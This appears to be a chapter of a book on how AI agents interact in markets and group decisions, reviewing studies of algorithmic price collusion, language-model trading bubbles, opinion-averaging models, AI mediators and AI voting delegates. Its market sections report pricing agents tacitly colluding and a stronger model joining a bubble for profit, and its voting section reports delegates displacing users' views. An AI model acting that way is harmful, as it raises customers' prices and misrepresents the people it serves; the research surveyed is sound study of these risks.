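Acting alike hurt the agents on the roads, but it can benefit sellers at their customers' expense, even without any agreement between them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers offer similar products that each cost 1.00 to make. If each seller picks the price that is best for itself given the other prices, all four charge 1.33 and each earns 0.08 per round. If they all charged 2.05, as a single owner of the four firms would, each would earn 0.20, and the share of customers who buy nothing would rise from about 2% to 24%.

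A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 in that round. If the others respond by dropping to the competitive price and staying there, the price-cutter has earned 0.42 after two rounds, slightly more than the 0.40 it would have earned by keeping its price at 2.05. After three rounds it has earned 0.50 instead of 0.60. A seller that looks at least three rounds ahead and expects this response should keep its price high.

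A pricing program can arrive at the same behaviour by trial and error. Many early simulations used Q-learning, a method that repeatedly updates its estimate of what each price will earn in the long run, given recent market prices. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. If its rival responds to price cuts by cutting prices too, the estimate for cutting falls and both programs can settle on high prices. Calvano and colleagues found this pattern in 2020. Their programs responded to a price cut by lowering prices for several rounds and then returned to the high price, although nobody had programmed them to do this.

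*Institutional AI* (2026) traces this worry to research on automated sellers in 1999, and by 2016 Chen and colleagues had found repricing programs widespread on Amazon's marketplace. The best-known field evidence is still Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, which found that in markets with two stations, margins rose only after both had adopted pricing software. If the software had simply helped each station set better prices, a single adopter should have gained too, so the pattern suggests the programs were responding to each other.

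The early simulations also had weaknesses. Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, and competitors can exploit it. Some researchers argued that its prices were high because the programs had not experimented enough, not because they had learned a strategy. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices, which suggests that high prices are far from inevitable when conventional programs compete.

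### Language models set prices

Language models remove the practical obstacles, because they can set sensible prices without special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for its next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, retaliation or price wars. The agents still settled on prices well above the competitive level.

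Small changes in the instructions had a large effect. One version told the agents to avoid anything that undermined profitability, and agents given it earned close to monopoly profits. Another reminded the agents that a lower price usually sells more, and their prices were lower, though still roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The reminder gave the agents no new information, since agents with the first version answered yes all 20 times they were asked whether a price below the competitor's would sell more.

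Agents with the first version also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the experiment to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that the written plans influence what the agents do. It doesn't show that writing about price wars explains most of the effect, since only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned them.

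Telling agents to care less about the future, an obvious remedy, barely changed prices when the researchers tried a version of it on the second set of instructions. The average price went from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. Perhaps the instruction drew their attention to the future while telling them to discount it.

The same researchers found this behaviour again in February 2026, when they repeated the GPT-4 experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, on its high reasoning setting. The agents charged 1.79 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. They captured about 43% of the extra profit a monopolist could have made.

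Collusion can also take other forms. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, two GPT agents that each sold two products divided the market, each withdrawing from the product the other could make more cheaply. In auctions run by Fish and colleagues, agents reminded of the benefits of low bids often bid well below what the item was worth to them, so the seller earned less.

Companies including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, have adopted generative AI for pricing, according to Fish and colleagues. There isn't yet enough public data to tell whether this has raised prices in real markets, so the evidence on language models comes from simulations.

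### Does variety restore competition?

Competing firms won't all use the same agent. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues tested whether differences between sellers lower prices. They varied how far ahead the agents looked, what data they had and how many competed. Most of the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
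|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A large and a small model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as economic theory predicts. A short-sighted seller has reason to undercut, and a seller with poor data can't tell when to retaliate. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price, and the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Collusion normally gets harder as sellers are added, so the high figure for three sellers is odd, but with five sellers collusion had almost disappeared.

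Lee's results are less reassuring. He put cheap models from four companies into the four-seller market and tested every combination in which all four agents were identical, every combination of two pairs, and one with an agent from each company, running each 20 times. Four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents captured none, because they raised their prices so far that they drove customers away, not because they competed.

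On average, mixing models didn't significantly reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets using the same companies' models, while markets that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one agent from each company was clearly less collusive than the single-model average. Using different models therefore doesn't reliably keep prices down, because the effect depends on whether the models differ in ways that make a high price hard to maintain.

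Gemini led prices upwards by opening highest, and the other models then priced a few cents below it. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. DeepSeek earned the largest share of the profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. A regulator that looked only for the firm that led prices upwards could miss other firms that profited from the increase.

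### What the agents can see

The information agents receive may matter more than the choice of model. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to set prices. In one, the agent saw the full history of its own and its rival's prices and set a new price every round. Two such agents kept prices high, even in the market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. In the other, the agent saw only a summary of past results and updated its pricing plan every 25 rounds. Two such agents drove prices down close to the competitive level.

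The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices the most, though single runs varied widely. When the agents could see the rival's prices in full, at least 96% of their notes discussed the rival. With summaries and hidden prices, no more than 6% did, and the agents wrote instead about which of their own prices had sold well.

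One run shows how quickly an agent can use what it sees. Its rival followed a rule of raising its price one step after a round with a sale and lowering it one step after a round without one. From the third round, the agent matched the rival's price. The two then split the customers, which counted as a sale under the rule, so the rival kept raising its price and the agent followed. By round 21 both were charging the maximum, and they stayed there.

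Hiding rivals' prices would be difficult in markets where shoppers need to see them, such as petrol stations and online shops. Telling the agents not to collude is a doubtful safeguard. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to a request to avoid collusion, but in experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which Lee summarises, a prohibition in the prompt didn't reduce collusion and outside enforcement did. How pricing law applies is a separate question, made harder because no human seller needs to have intended the collusion.

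Sellers have a reason to adopt language models even if prices don't rise. Over 2,000 rounds against conventional learning programs, Bichler and colleagues' second kind of agent earned 71% to 72% of the total profit, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still learning. Customers would welcome the lower prices at first. But the agent's advantage would lead more sellers to use similar agents, and the effect on prices would then depend on how each firm had set them up.

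### Faster than people can react

In financial markets, programs have been reacting to one another for much longer. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down about 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced this "flash crash" largely to one investment firm's automated order to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

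High-speed trading firms bought the futures and quickly resold them, often to one another. That increased the volume, so the selling program sold even faster. An automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover soon afterwards. Prosecutors later blamed part of the selling pressure on a London trader who had placed fake sell orders. The selling program followed its owner's instructions exactly, but those instructions became dangerous when other programs' trading raised the volume, the only number it tracked.

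Much of today's trading is too fast for a person to take part in. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied races on the London Stock Exchange, in which several firms try to be first to act on the same news. For a leading share there was about one race a minute. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times as long. By then the fastest firm has already bought at the old price, and a slower trader gets the new price. One proposed remedy is batch auctions, which collect orders and fill them together.

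Trading programs may also learn to compete less aggressively. In a simulation by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, speculators that used Q-learning sustained higher profits than competition should have allowed. These profits came at the expense of other investors, much as colluding sellers profit at the expense of shoppers.

Language models can influence decisions such as which shares to hold and when to sell, but they usually take a second or more to answer, so they can't win trading races that last millionths of a second. Lloyds Banking Group found in 2025 that 56% of British adults had used AI to help manage their money in the past year, and that 37% of those users had it research or recommend investments. If many of these users consult the same few models, their trades could become correlated even though each person places their own orders.

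### Do language-model traders produce bubbles?

A bubble is a rise in price far above what an asset is worth, usually followed by a crash. People can disagree about what an asset in a real market is worth, so researchers use artificial markets where the value is known. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a share that paid an average dividend of 0.70 per round, while cash earned 5% interest. The share was worth 0.70 / 0.05 = 14, and the experimenters bought it back for 14 at the end. Nobody had a good reason to pay much more unless they expected to resell it at an even higher price.

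In the 19 human markets, people paid far more than the true value, and the average price was typically about 21 away from it. When 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o traded among themselves, the price was typically within 1 of the true value. Among the models that did worse, GPT-3.5 was typically off by about 5, and Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash. When the researchers put six models into one market, the price stayed near 14 in two of three runs and formed a bubble in the other. They concluded that language models mostly trade by the textbook and vary less in their strategies than people do.

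Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used a very similar market and reached a different conclusion. Across the markets they ran with 14 models, the average price rose above 14 and later fell back. The agents expected recent price rises to continue, and like many human investors, they were quick to sell shares that had gained and slow to sell those that had lost. When prices were rising, they wrote more often about buying overpriced shares to resell.

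The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ouyang and Sui averaged over models that behaved very differently. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 priced the share almost perfectly, while markets of GPT-4o mini or the earlier Llama 3.1 were typically off by more than 10. When they analysed the agents' reasoning, Ouyang and Sui also counted any price above 14 as part of a bubble, which is a very low threshold. Both experiments support the view that some models produce bubbles and others don't, and an average could show a bubble or not depending on which models it includes.

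Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, made bubbles easier to start. In their market, six participants forecast the next price, and the current price depends on the average forecast:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The asset is worth 60, because if everyone forecasts 60, the price is exactly 60. But if everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98, so a badly wrong forecast turns out to be nearly correct. Participants earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price. If they all kept forecasting 100, each would earn over 90% of the maximum, and anyone who forecast 60 instead would earn nothing.

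Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble only if the price stayed above 300, five times the true value, for at least three rounds. Five of the six human groups in an earlier experiment had produced one. Among 15 language models, four produced a bubble every time, one did so in 40% of runs and ten never did. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast the true value, 60. The models that formed bubbles tended to be of middling ability. They could project an accelerating trend but were less likely to work out what the asset was worth. One of them, Qwen3-14B, stopped producing bubbles when its reasoning was turned off.

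These markets were therefore predictable when all the agents were alike, but not necessarily safe. Six copies of a model that valued the asset correctly kept the price at that value, while six copies of a trend-following model almost always drove it up sharply. The outcome became unpredictable when the market combined six different models, only two of which produced bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. About half of the 50 runs with this mix produced a bubble, in some cases after a calm first half. Variety among human drivers probably helped on the roads because their differences cancelled out, but in this market a few trend-following models could draw the others into a bubble.

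Adding a better model didn't reliably stabilize prices. When Gemini 3 Flash joined five copies of Qwen3-14B, it soon stopped forecasting a price of 60, inferred how the others were making their predictions and began following the trend too. It earned 536 per round on average, while the Qwen agents earned 388. The bubbles also rose and burst faster than in markets with six Qwen agents. GPT-5 mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously. It earned only 320, and the bubbles grew more slowly.

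Some of the models may have had the answers in advance. Gemini 3 Flash identified the experiment, which researchers first ran with people years ago, and sometimes cited the price formula without being given it. Its perfect forecasts of 60 could partly depend on that information, and it might price an unfamiliar asset less well. These artificial markets also had no human traders, so they can't show how people would fare alongside the agents.

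Ouyang and Sui shrank the bubbles by telling every agent to give less weight to recent prices and more to what the share was worth. Prices then stayed much closer to 14. Telling agents to chase trends made the bubbles larger. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require calming instructions in commercial trading agents. Such a rule would have to cover nearly everyone, because in a market like Saxena and colleagues', an agent that ignored a rising price would earn nothing until the bubble burst. Its owner would be tempted to change the instructions.

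## How agents change what a group comes to agree on

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of how a discussion, such as the committee's talks about its repair budget, brings opinions together. Each member starts with a number, and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of their own number and those of the people they listen to. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) gives the model in matrix form:

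x(t + 1) = W x(t)

Here x(t) lists everyone's opinions in round t, and each row of W contains one member's weights, which add up to 1. If all members can influence one another, at least indirectly, and all give some weight to their own opinion, their opinions converge to the same weighted average of the starting opinions. A member's influence weight is the weight of their starting opinion in that average.

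### Who listens to whom

Suppose a group contains people, whose average opinion is H, and AI agents, whose average opinion is A. In each round people give the agents' average a weight of a, and agents give the people's average a weight of b:

new H = (1 − a)H + aA

new A = (1 − b)A + bH

Multiply the first line by b and the second by a, then add them. The cross terms cancel, which leaves b × new H + a × new A = bH + aA. This sum therefore stays the same in every round. Once both sides hold the same final opinion F, the sum equals (a + b)F, so

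F = (b × starting H + a × starting A) / (a + b)

The agents' combined influence weight is a/(a + b), where a is the fraction of the gap between the two groups that the people close each round and b is the fraction that the agents close. If a is 0.20 and b is 0.05, the weight is 80%. If the people start at $10,000 and the agents at $20,000, the people move to $12,000 and the agents to $19,500 after one round, and both groups eventually agree on $18,000.

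The formula doesn't include the number of agents, so four agents would share the same 80% as forty. But the number of agents can affect a and b, because people in a group with many agents hear from them more often. If members meet at random and everyone moves equally far towards each partner, the agents' influence equals their share of the group. If people move twice as far as agents, the agents have 22% of the influence when they make up an eighth of the group, 50% at a third and 86% at three quarters.

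*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that averaging can't move an opinion outside the range of the starting opinions, so the model can't describe a committee that realises all its first figures were too low. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) covers versions of the model in which members stick to their first opinion, lean towards a fixed bias or give more weight to those who already agree with them.

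### Describing one shape forty times

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents join a group that has to develop a shared way of describing something. Each group had 24 players, who all saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds the players met in random pairs and independently wrote one sentence about the figure. They then saw their partner's sentence and a similarity score, which determined their pay.

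The people came from Chinese universities and wrote in English. They knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with instructions to earn as much as possible.

| Agents among the 24 players | Similarity of final descriptions | Compared with people alone | Who adapted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | | |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.75 | 8% stronger | Agents, though not clearly |
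| 8 (33%) | 0.53 | 23% weaker | People |
| 12 (50%) | 0.59 | 15% weaker | People |
| 18 (75%) | 0.73 | 4% stronger | People |

The groups with three and with 18 agents reached about the same level of agreement, but on different kinds of description. With three agents, typical words in the final descriptions included "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, they included "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1, the use of comparisons with real things fell from 0.80 to 0.05, and descriptions of the figure doing something disappeared. Earlier research on such games suggests that a short comparison is easier to remember and reuse than a list of parts. People in the group with 18 agents were also less happy with the final description, although that group included only six people.

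To find out where the final vocabulary came from, Chen and colleagues took the words that appeared in each of the last five rounds and counted who had used them soon after they first came up. With eight agents in the group, the agents' score was 60.7%. The score corrects for head count, so 50% would mean that an agent and a person contributed equally. At 60.7%, each agent contributed about one and a half times as much as each person. The agents made up a third of the players and contributed roughly 44% of the total.

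A similar score measured the ideas behind the descriptions, such as whether the figure is an animal or a set of triangles. It was only about 36% in that group but reached 100% with 18 agents. Agents could influence the wording while making up a much smaller share of the group than they needed to determine the ideas.

### Stubborn agents and weaker ones

Chen and colleagues then kept the number of agents at eight but changed their behaviour. When the researchers prompted the agents to stick to their own wording, the final descriptions were 10% less similar, but the agents' influence on ideas, relative to their influence on wording, more than doubled. When the researchers prompted them to imitate their partners, that relative influence fell by 43% and agreement didn't change significantly.

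The averaging model predicts most of this. Stubborn agents have a lower b, which raises their influence, a/(a + b). A lower b also slows agreement, because the gap between the two sides shrinks in each round to 1 − a − b of its previous size. Imitative agents have a higher b and therefore less influence. When agents were given neither instruction, people adapted more than agents did during the first 20 rounds, which corresponds to a higher a than b. The agents also started out much closer to one another than the people did, so people who met several agents kept hearing much the same description.

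The model doesn't explain why agreement was weakest with eight agents. The number of agents can't be the whole reason, because when Chen and colleagues replaced the eight with agents running on a smaller model from the same family, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73. The researchers think the smaller model changed its wording too often to pull people in any direction, so the people converged among themselves. At this share of agents, the more capable model led to less agreement, even though it was better at getting its own ideas adopted.

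In a questionnaire after the game, people were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI wrote it, but more willing if it was similar to what the rest of the group wrote. In the group with 18 agents, this reluctance had disappeared. This suggests that labelling agents could help people keep their own conventions while agents are few, but might do little once agents set the norm.

All of these results need repeating. Chen and colleagues used a single figure and ran only one group of 24 for each condition. Players in a group influence one another, so some of the differences could be ordinary variation between groups. The most useful result for people, that a few adaptable agents help them agree on their own terms, depends on one group with three agents.

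### A minority that never gives way

If agents ignore people completely, b is 0 and the agents' influence is 100%, however small a is. In the averaging model, a single member who never changes their opinion and gets a little attention from everyone eventually decides the outcome.

Conventions are harder to shift, because people can't partly adopt them. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), 194 people in ten groups played a naming game. Random pairs saw a face and each typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Once everyone in a group used the same name, the researchers planted players who always used a different one.

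In the five groups where planted players made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the others had adopted the new name by the end. In the five groups where planted players made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the others adopted it. In one case, a single extra planted player determined whether the new name caught on.

A threshold can arise because people go by recent experience. Suppose players switch when more than half of their last 12 partners used the new name. If a fifth of partners use it, a player will see such a majority about 0.4% of the time, and if a quarter use it, 1.4% of the time. Each player who switches makes the next switch more likely.

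Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% threshold is not universal. In their model, it rises when people have longer memories or are attached to the old convention. The planted players also weren't language models. But AI agents make large committed minorities easy to create. In an online community of 1,000 people, 334 added accounts would make up a quarter of the total, and a single operator could run them all and keep them promoting the same convention. The same mechanism could spread a useful convention, such as a clearer way of reporting faults, so whether people benefit depends on what the minority promotes and who chose it.

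### Bots that make deliberate mistakes

Much simpler programs have helped people coordinate. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) placed people in networks of 20 and asked each to choose green, orange or purple. The group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour, and everyone earned more the sooner that happened. Players saw only their own neighbours, so a group could get stuck with a conflict that nobody could fix by changing their own colour.

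In some groups, three bots took the places of three people. The most successful bots had the most neighbours and chose a colour at random 10% of the time, otherwise picking whichever colour caused the fewest conflicts. They cut the median time to a solution from 232 seconds to 103, and 85% of groups with these bots solved the puzzle within the five-minute limit, compared with 67% of all-human groups. The random choices broke up deadlocks, and the benefit spread to people who weren't connected to a bot. Bots didn't significantly help if they never chose at random, chose at random 30% of the time, or sat at the edge of the network.

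Of the nine combinations of randomness and position, only this one clearly beat the all-human groups, so the exact figure of 10% deserves some caution. The conditions were also favourable, since everyone wanted the same outcome, a solution always existed, and the bots had no preference between solutions. The bots helped most when the puzzle had few solutions, and they still helped when people knew they were bots.

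Bots can also help when people are tempted to let others contribute in their place. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis used bots to change who was connected to whom in a game where players decided whether to contribute to a common good. The share who cooperated rose from 60% to 79% over the game. In a real community, being able to change whom people deal with gives whoever programs the bots considerable power.

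### A mediator that drafts the group's statement

An AI mediator has a more visible role. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested one called the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. In a typical session, five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses the predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show the group. People rank these drafts and criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

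Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with some training and a generous bonus, not professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator. The better evidence is how participants' own views changed. After groups used the machine, the margin between the two sides within a group grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not become more united.

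The Habermas Machine's statements still reflected dissenters' opinions. In groups that disagreed, an average of 29% of members were in the minority. The first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%, and the statements written after the criticisms gave them 36%. Ordinary AI summaries may be less fair. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models tend to under-represent minority positions when they summarise large numbers of comments. The difference may be because the Habermas Machine makes a separate prediction for each person and lets people object. Those predictions can also be unfair, because language models may be less accurate about people who write in non-standard English or another language, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes.

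Everyone in the group reads the mediator's draft, so a slanted draft could influence them all. In a trial with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements caused shifts like this, but they did not test a mediator that someone had set up to favour one side. Their mediator also did not check facts, so a group with false beliefs could endorse a false statement.

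A slant can also build up when each person has a separate writing assistant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models networks where AI rewrites some of the messages before others read them. Suppose the AI moves every message one point in the same direction on a 100-point scale, a change that would look small in any single message. Suppose also that people form their opinion by giving 80% weight to what they read and 20% to their starting opinion. The shift carries over from round to round, and the average opinion settles 0.8/0.2 = 4 points away from where it would otherwise have been.

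*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, because people should be able to reason together without someone steering them towards agreement. The paper concludes that approval of the final text isn't enough, and that people must be able to trace and contest how the system used their words. In a survey of 1,850 Germans that *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reviews, respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it.

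Having an AI speak for people who are afraid to disagree can also backfire. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), junior members of a group felt less marginalised when an AI posted its own counterarguments. When it also paraphrased and posted the juniors' private objections, they felt less ownership of what it wrote. Senior members often discounted the AI's messages.

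### Several agents on the same side

In conversation, an agent can persuade people about as well as another person can. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), 200 people discussed disputed policies in Hebrew, and their opinions shifted by similar amounts whether they talked to a language model or a person.

Several agents together can put social pressure on people. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people took part in a conversation where one agent tried to persuade both them and a second agent. They changed their attitudes more if the second agent gave in than if it held out. Agents can influence a decision this way without having a vote. One operator could script both agents, so the second agent's change of position is not independent evidence.

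Agreement among agents is useful if it reflects accuracy. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people predicted outcomes such as whether an offender would commit another crime, with advice from three or five AIs. When all five AIs agreed, the AIs' predictions were highly accurate and people did well to follow them. When the five split almost evenly, their advice didn't improve people's accuracy.

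### Agreement and accuracy

The averaging model shows how a group can agree completely and still judge badly. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent, the final opinion is as accurate as the plain average of

1 / (sum of the squared influence weights)

opinions. Take 20 people and five agents. If all 25 have equal influence, the formula gives 25. If the agents have 80% of the influence, it gives about 8, and if all five agents also make the same error, it gives fewer than 2. The group would reach full agreement in each case. If the agents were much more accurate than the people, their influence could still improve the result. But talking can also make a group less accurate without any change in who is connected to whom.

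AI agents also agree more readily than people do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave agents the answers that real people had held before a discussion, then had the agents discuss the problem instead. Of the human groups, 24% had reached full agreement. The agent groups did so far more often, though their accuracy improved only modestly more than the human groups' had. An organiser who used AI stand-ins to try out a debate would probably expect much more agreement than real people would reach.

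Two experiments with AI facilitators show the difference in human groups. Both used a hidden profile task, in which members have different facts and can reliably identify the best option only by combining them. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues had 281 groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event. Each person's facts made the second-best city look best. All five members reported the same decision in 254 of the groups, but only 21% to 31% of groups chose the best city, depending on the kind of help they had.

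An AI facilitator based on GPT-4o encouraged quiet members to speak. All five members contributed a new fact in 61% of its groups, compared with 39% of groups without help, and its groups mentioned about three more facts on average. But groups with the facilitator chose the best city only 23% of the time, compared with 31% for groups without help, a difference that could easily be chance. If the groups with the facilitator had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city. Most of the groups that failed had mentioned the necessary facts but didn't use them.

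*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 138 groups of three that had to choose the best of three job candidates. Some had a facilitator based on GPT-5, which wasn't given the right answer. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon, but only when it judged that this would help. All three members chose the right candidate in 33% of groups without the facilitator and 57% of groups with it. The result was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

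The newer model and the better-timed messages may explain the improvement, but the task was also easier. In Córdova and colleagues' groups, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so members did not start with a shared preference for the wrong one. A group also counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with the facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous about any candidate. Some of the gain could therefore come from persuading the third member when the other two had already chosen correctly, which would matter to a committee that needs unanimity but would not change a majority decision.

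## Votes cast by AI delegates

An AI agent can take part in a vote in three ways, and faithful representation means something different in each. It can advise its principal, who then decides how to vote. It can cast the vote its principal would have cast. Or it can cast the vote it judges best for its principal, regardless of what the principal would have chosen.

A faithful adviser gives accurate information and doesn't steer voters. One test is to give an adviser to randomly chosen voters and compare their votes with those of voters without one. A difference doesn't prove bias, since people may change their minds for good reasons. But if two advisers given the same facts shift voters in opposite directions, at least one of them is steering.

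If an agent is supposed to vote as its principal would, researchers can ask the principal to vote on many questions, hide some of the answers from the agent and check whether it predicts them. The direction of the errors matters as well as their number, because ten wrong votes split evenly between two sides cancel out in the total, while ten for the same side shift the margin by 20.

Political theorists call a representative who relies on their own judgement a trustee. A trustee can vote against its principal's wishes and still serve the principal well, so comparing its votes with the principal's doesn't settle whether it is faithful. Better evidence would be whether the principal endorses the votes after learning the reasons and seeing the consequences.

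### When thirty delegates vote as one

Suppose 70 people and 30 AI delegates vote on a yes-or-no question. Each person is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others. The human margin (yes votes minus no votes) then averages zero, with a standard deviation of √70, or about 8.4 votes. If all 30 delegates vote yes, people can defeat them only if at least 51 of the 70 vote no, so yes wins over 99.9% of the time. Even if each person has a 60% chance of voting no, yes wins about 97% of the time.

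The bloc also takes away nearly all of each person's influence. Among 100 independent voters, each person has about an 8% chance of deciding the result, if a coin toss settles ties. With the bloc, that chance falls to about one in 7,000.

If the delegates instead follow 30 principals who differ as much as everybody else, the group behaves like 100 independent voters, and each side wins equally often. Real delegates may fall somewhere between these two cases. If each follows its principal half the time and otherwise votes yes, the model's default, yes wins about 93% of the time. If the delegates fall back on the default only a fifth of the time, yes wins 69% of the time, no wins 24%, and the rest are ties.

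AI delegates distort a vote when they vote identically for people who want different things, because 30 such votes carry no more information than one. But if 30 tenants all want the lift repaired, their delegates should all vote for it, and a cap on agents' voting power would treat those tenants unfairly.

### How well models predict people's votes

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between random pairs of 67 policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on some of these choices and tested them on others. The models generally did better than a rule that assumed left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing voters Bolsonaro's, so they had learned some preferences that cross party lines. Beating this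 rule is a weak test for an agent that casts somebody's vote, but the models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo, were also much weaker than current ones.

The accuracy of AI delegates depends heavily on the ballot. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) gave six language models descriptions of real voters and compared the models' votes with the voters' own. In American presidential elections with two candidates, the votes matched 84.5% of the time. The researchers also used data from Aarau, a Swiss town where residents voted on how to spend part of the public budget. On a score that compares projects two at a time, the match was 28% for a practice ballot and 6% for the real one, which had many more options.

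The models' choices also depended on the form of the ballot. People's preferences were 97% consistent whether they picked one project, approved several or divided points among them, compared with 71% to 76% for most of the models. A conventional prediction program with the same information about the voters did slightly better than the language models. In a separate budgeting experiment, *LLM Voting* (2024) found that the models' votes were less diverse than people's, which makes separate delegates act as a bloc.

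*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies a public website where AI delegates already vote on behalf of real users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps written notes. It can then join discussions on its own, where it writes an opinion and ranks possible group statements. A voting rule determines the winning statement from the agents' rankings. The user may not know that the discussion took place.

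Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive, and neither did running the agent outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models. Low and colleagues had only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests that the model's own view of a topic was displacing the user's.

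Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email showed them the action most likely to misrepresent them. Only eight of the 91 users had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied and some may never have looked, so the lack of revisions isn't evidence that the agents represented them well. Correcting an agent's notes affected only later discussions, not the opinions it had already submitted elsewhere.

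### Standing in for people who don't vote

Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether AI could make up for low turnout. They used survey answers to identify Aarau voters who resembled likely abstainers because they had little interest in politics, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions. They removed these people's ballots, replaced some with AI votes and checked whether the original winning projects won again.

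The AI votes restored more of the original result when they replaced likely abstainers than when they replaced voters chosen at random, but the difference was less than one project on average. The "abstainers" had all actually voted, which is how the researchers knew what they wanted. People who really stay at home may differ from them. Some people also abstain on purpose, and Majumdar and colleagues don't propose AI votes for them.

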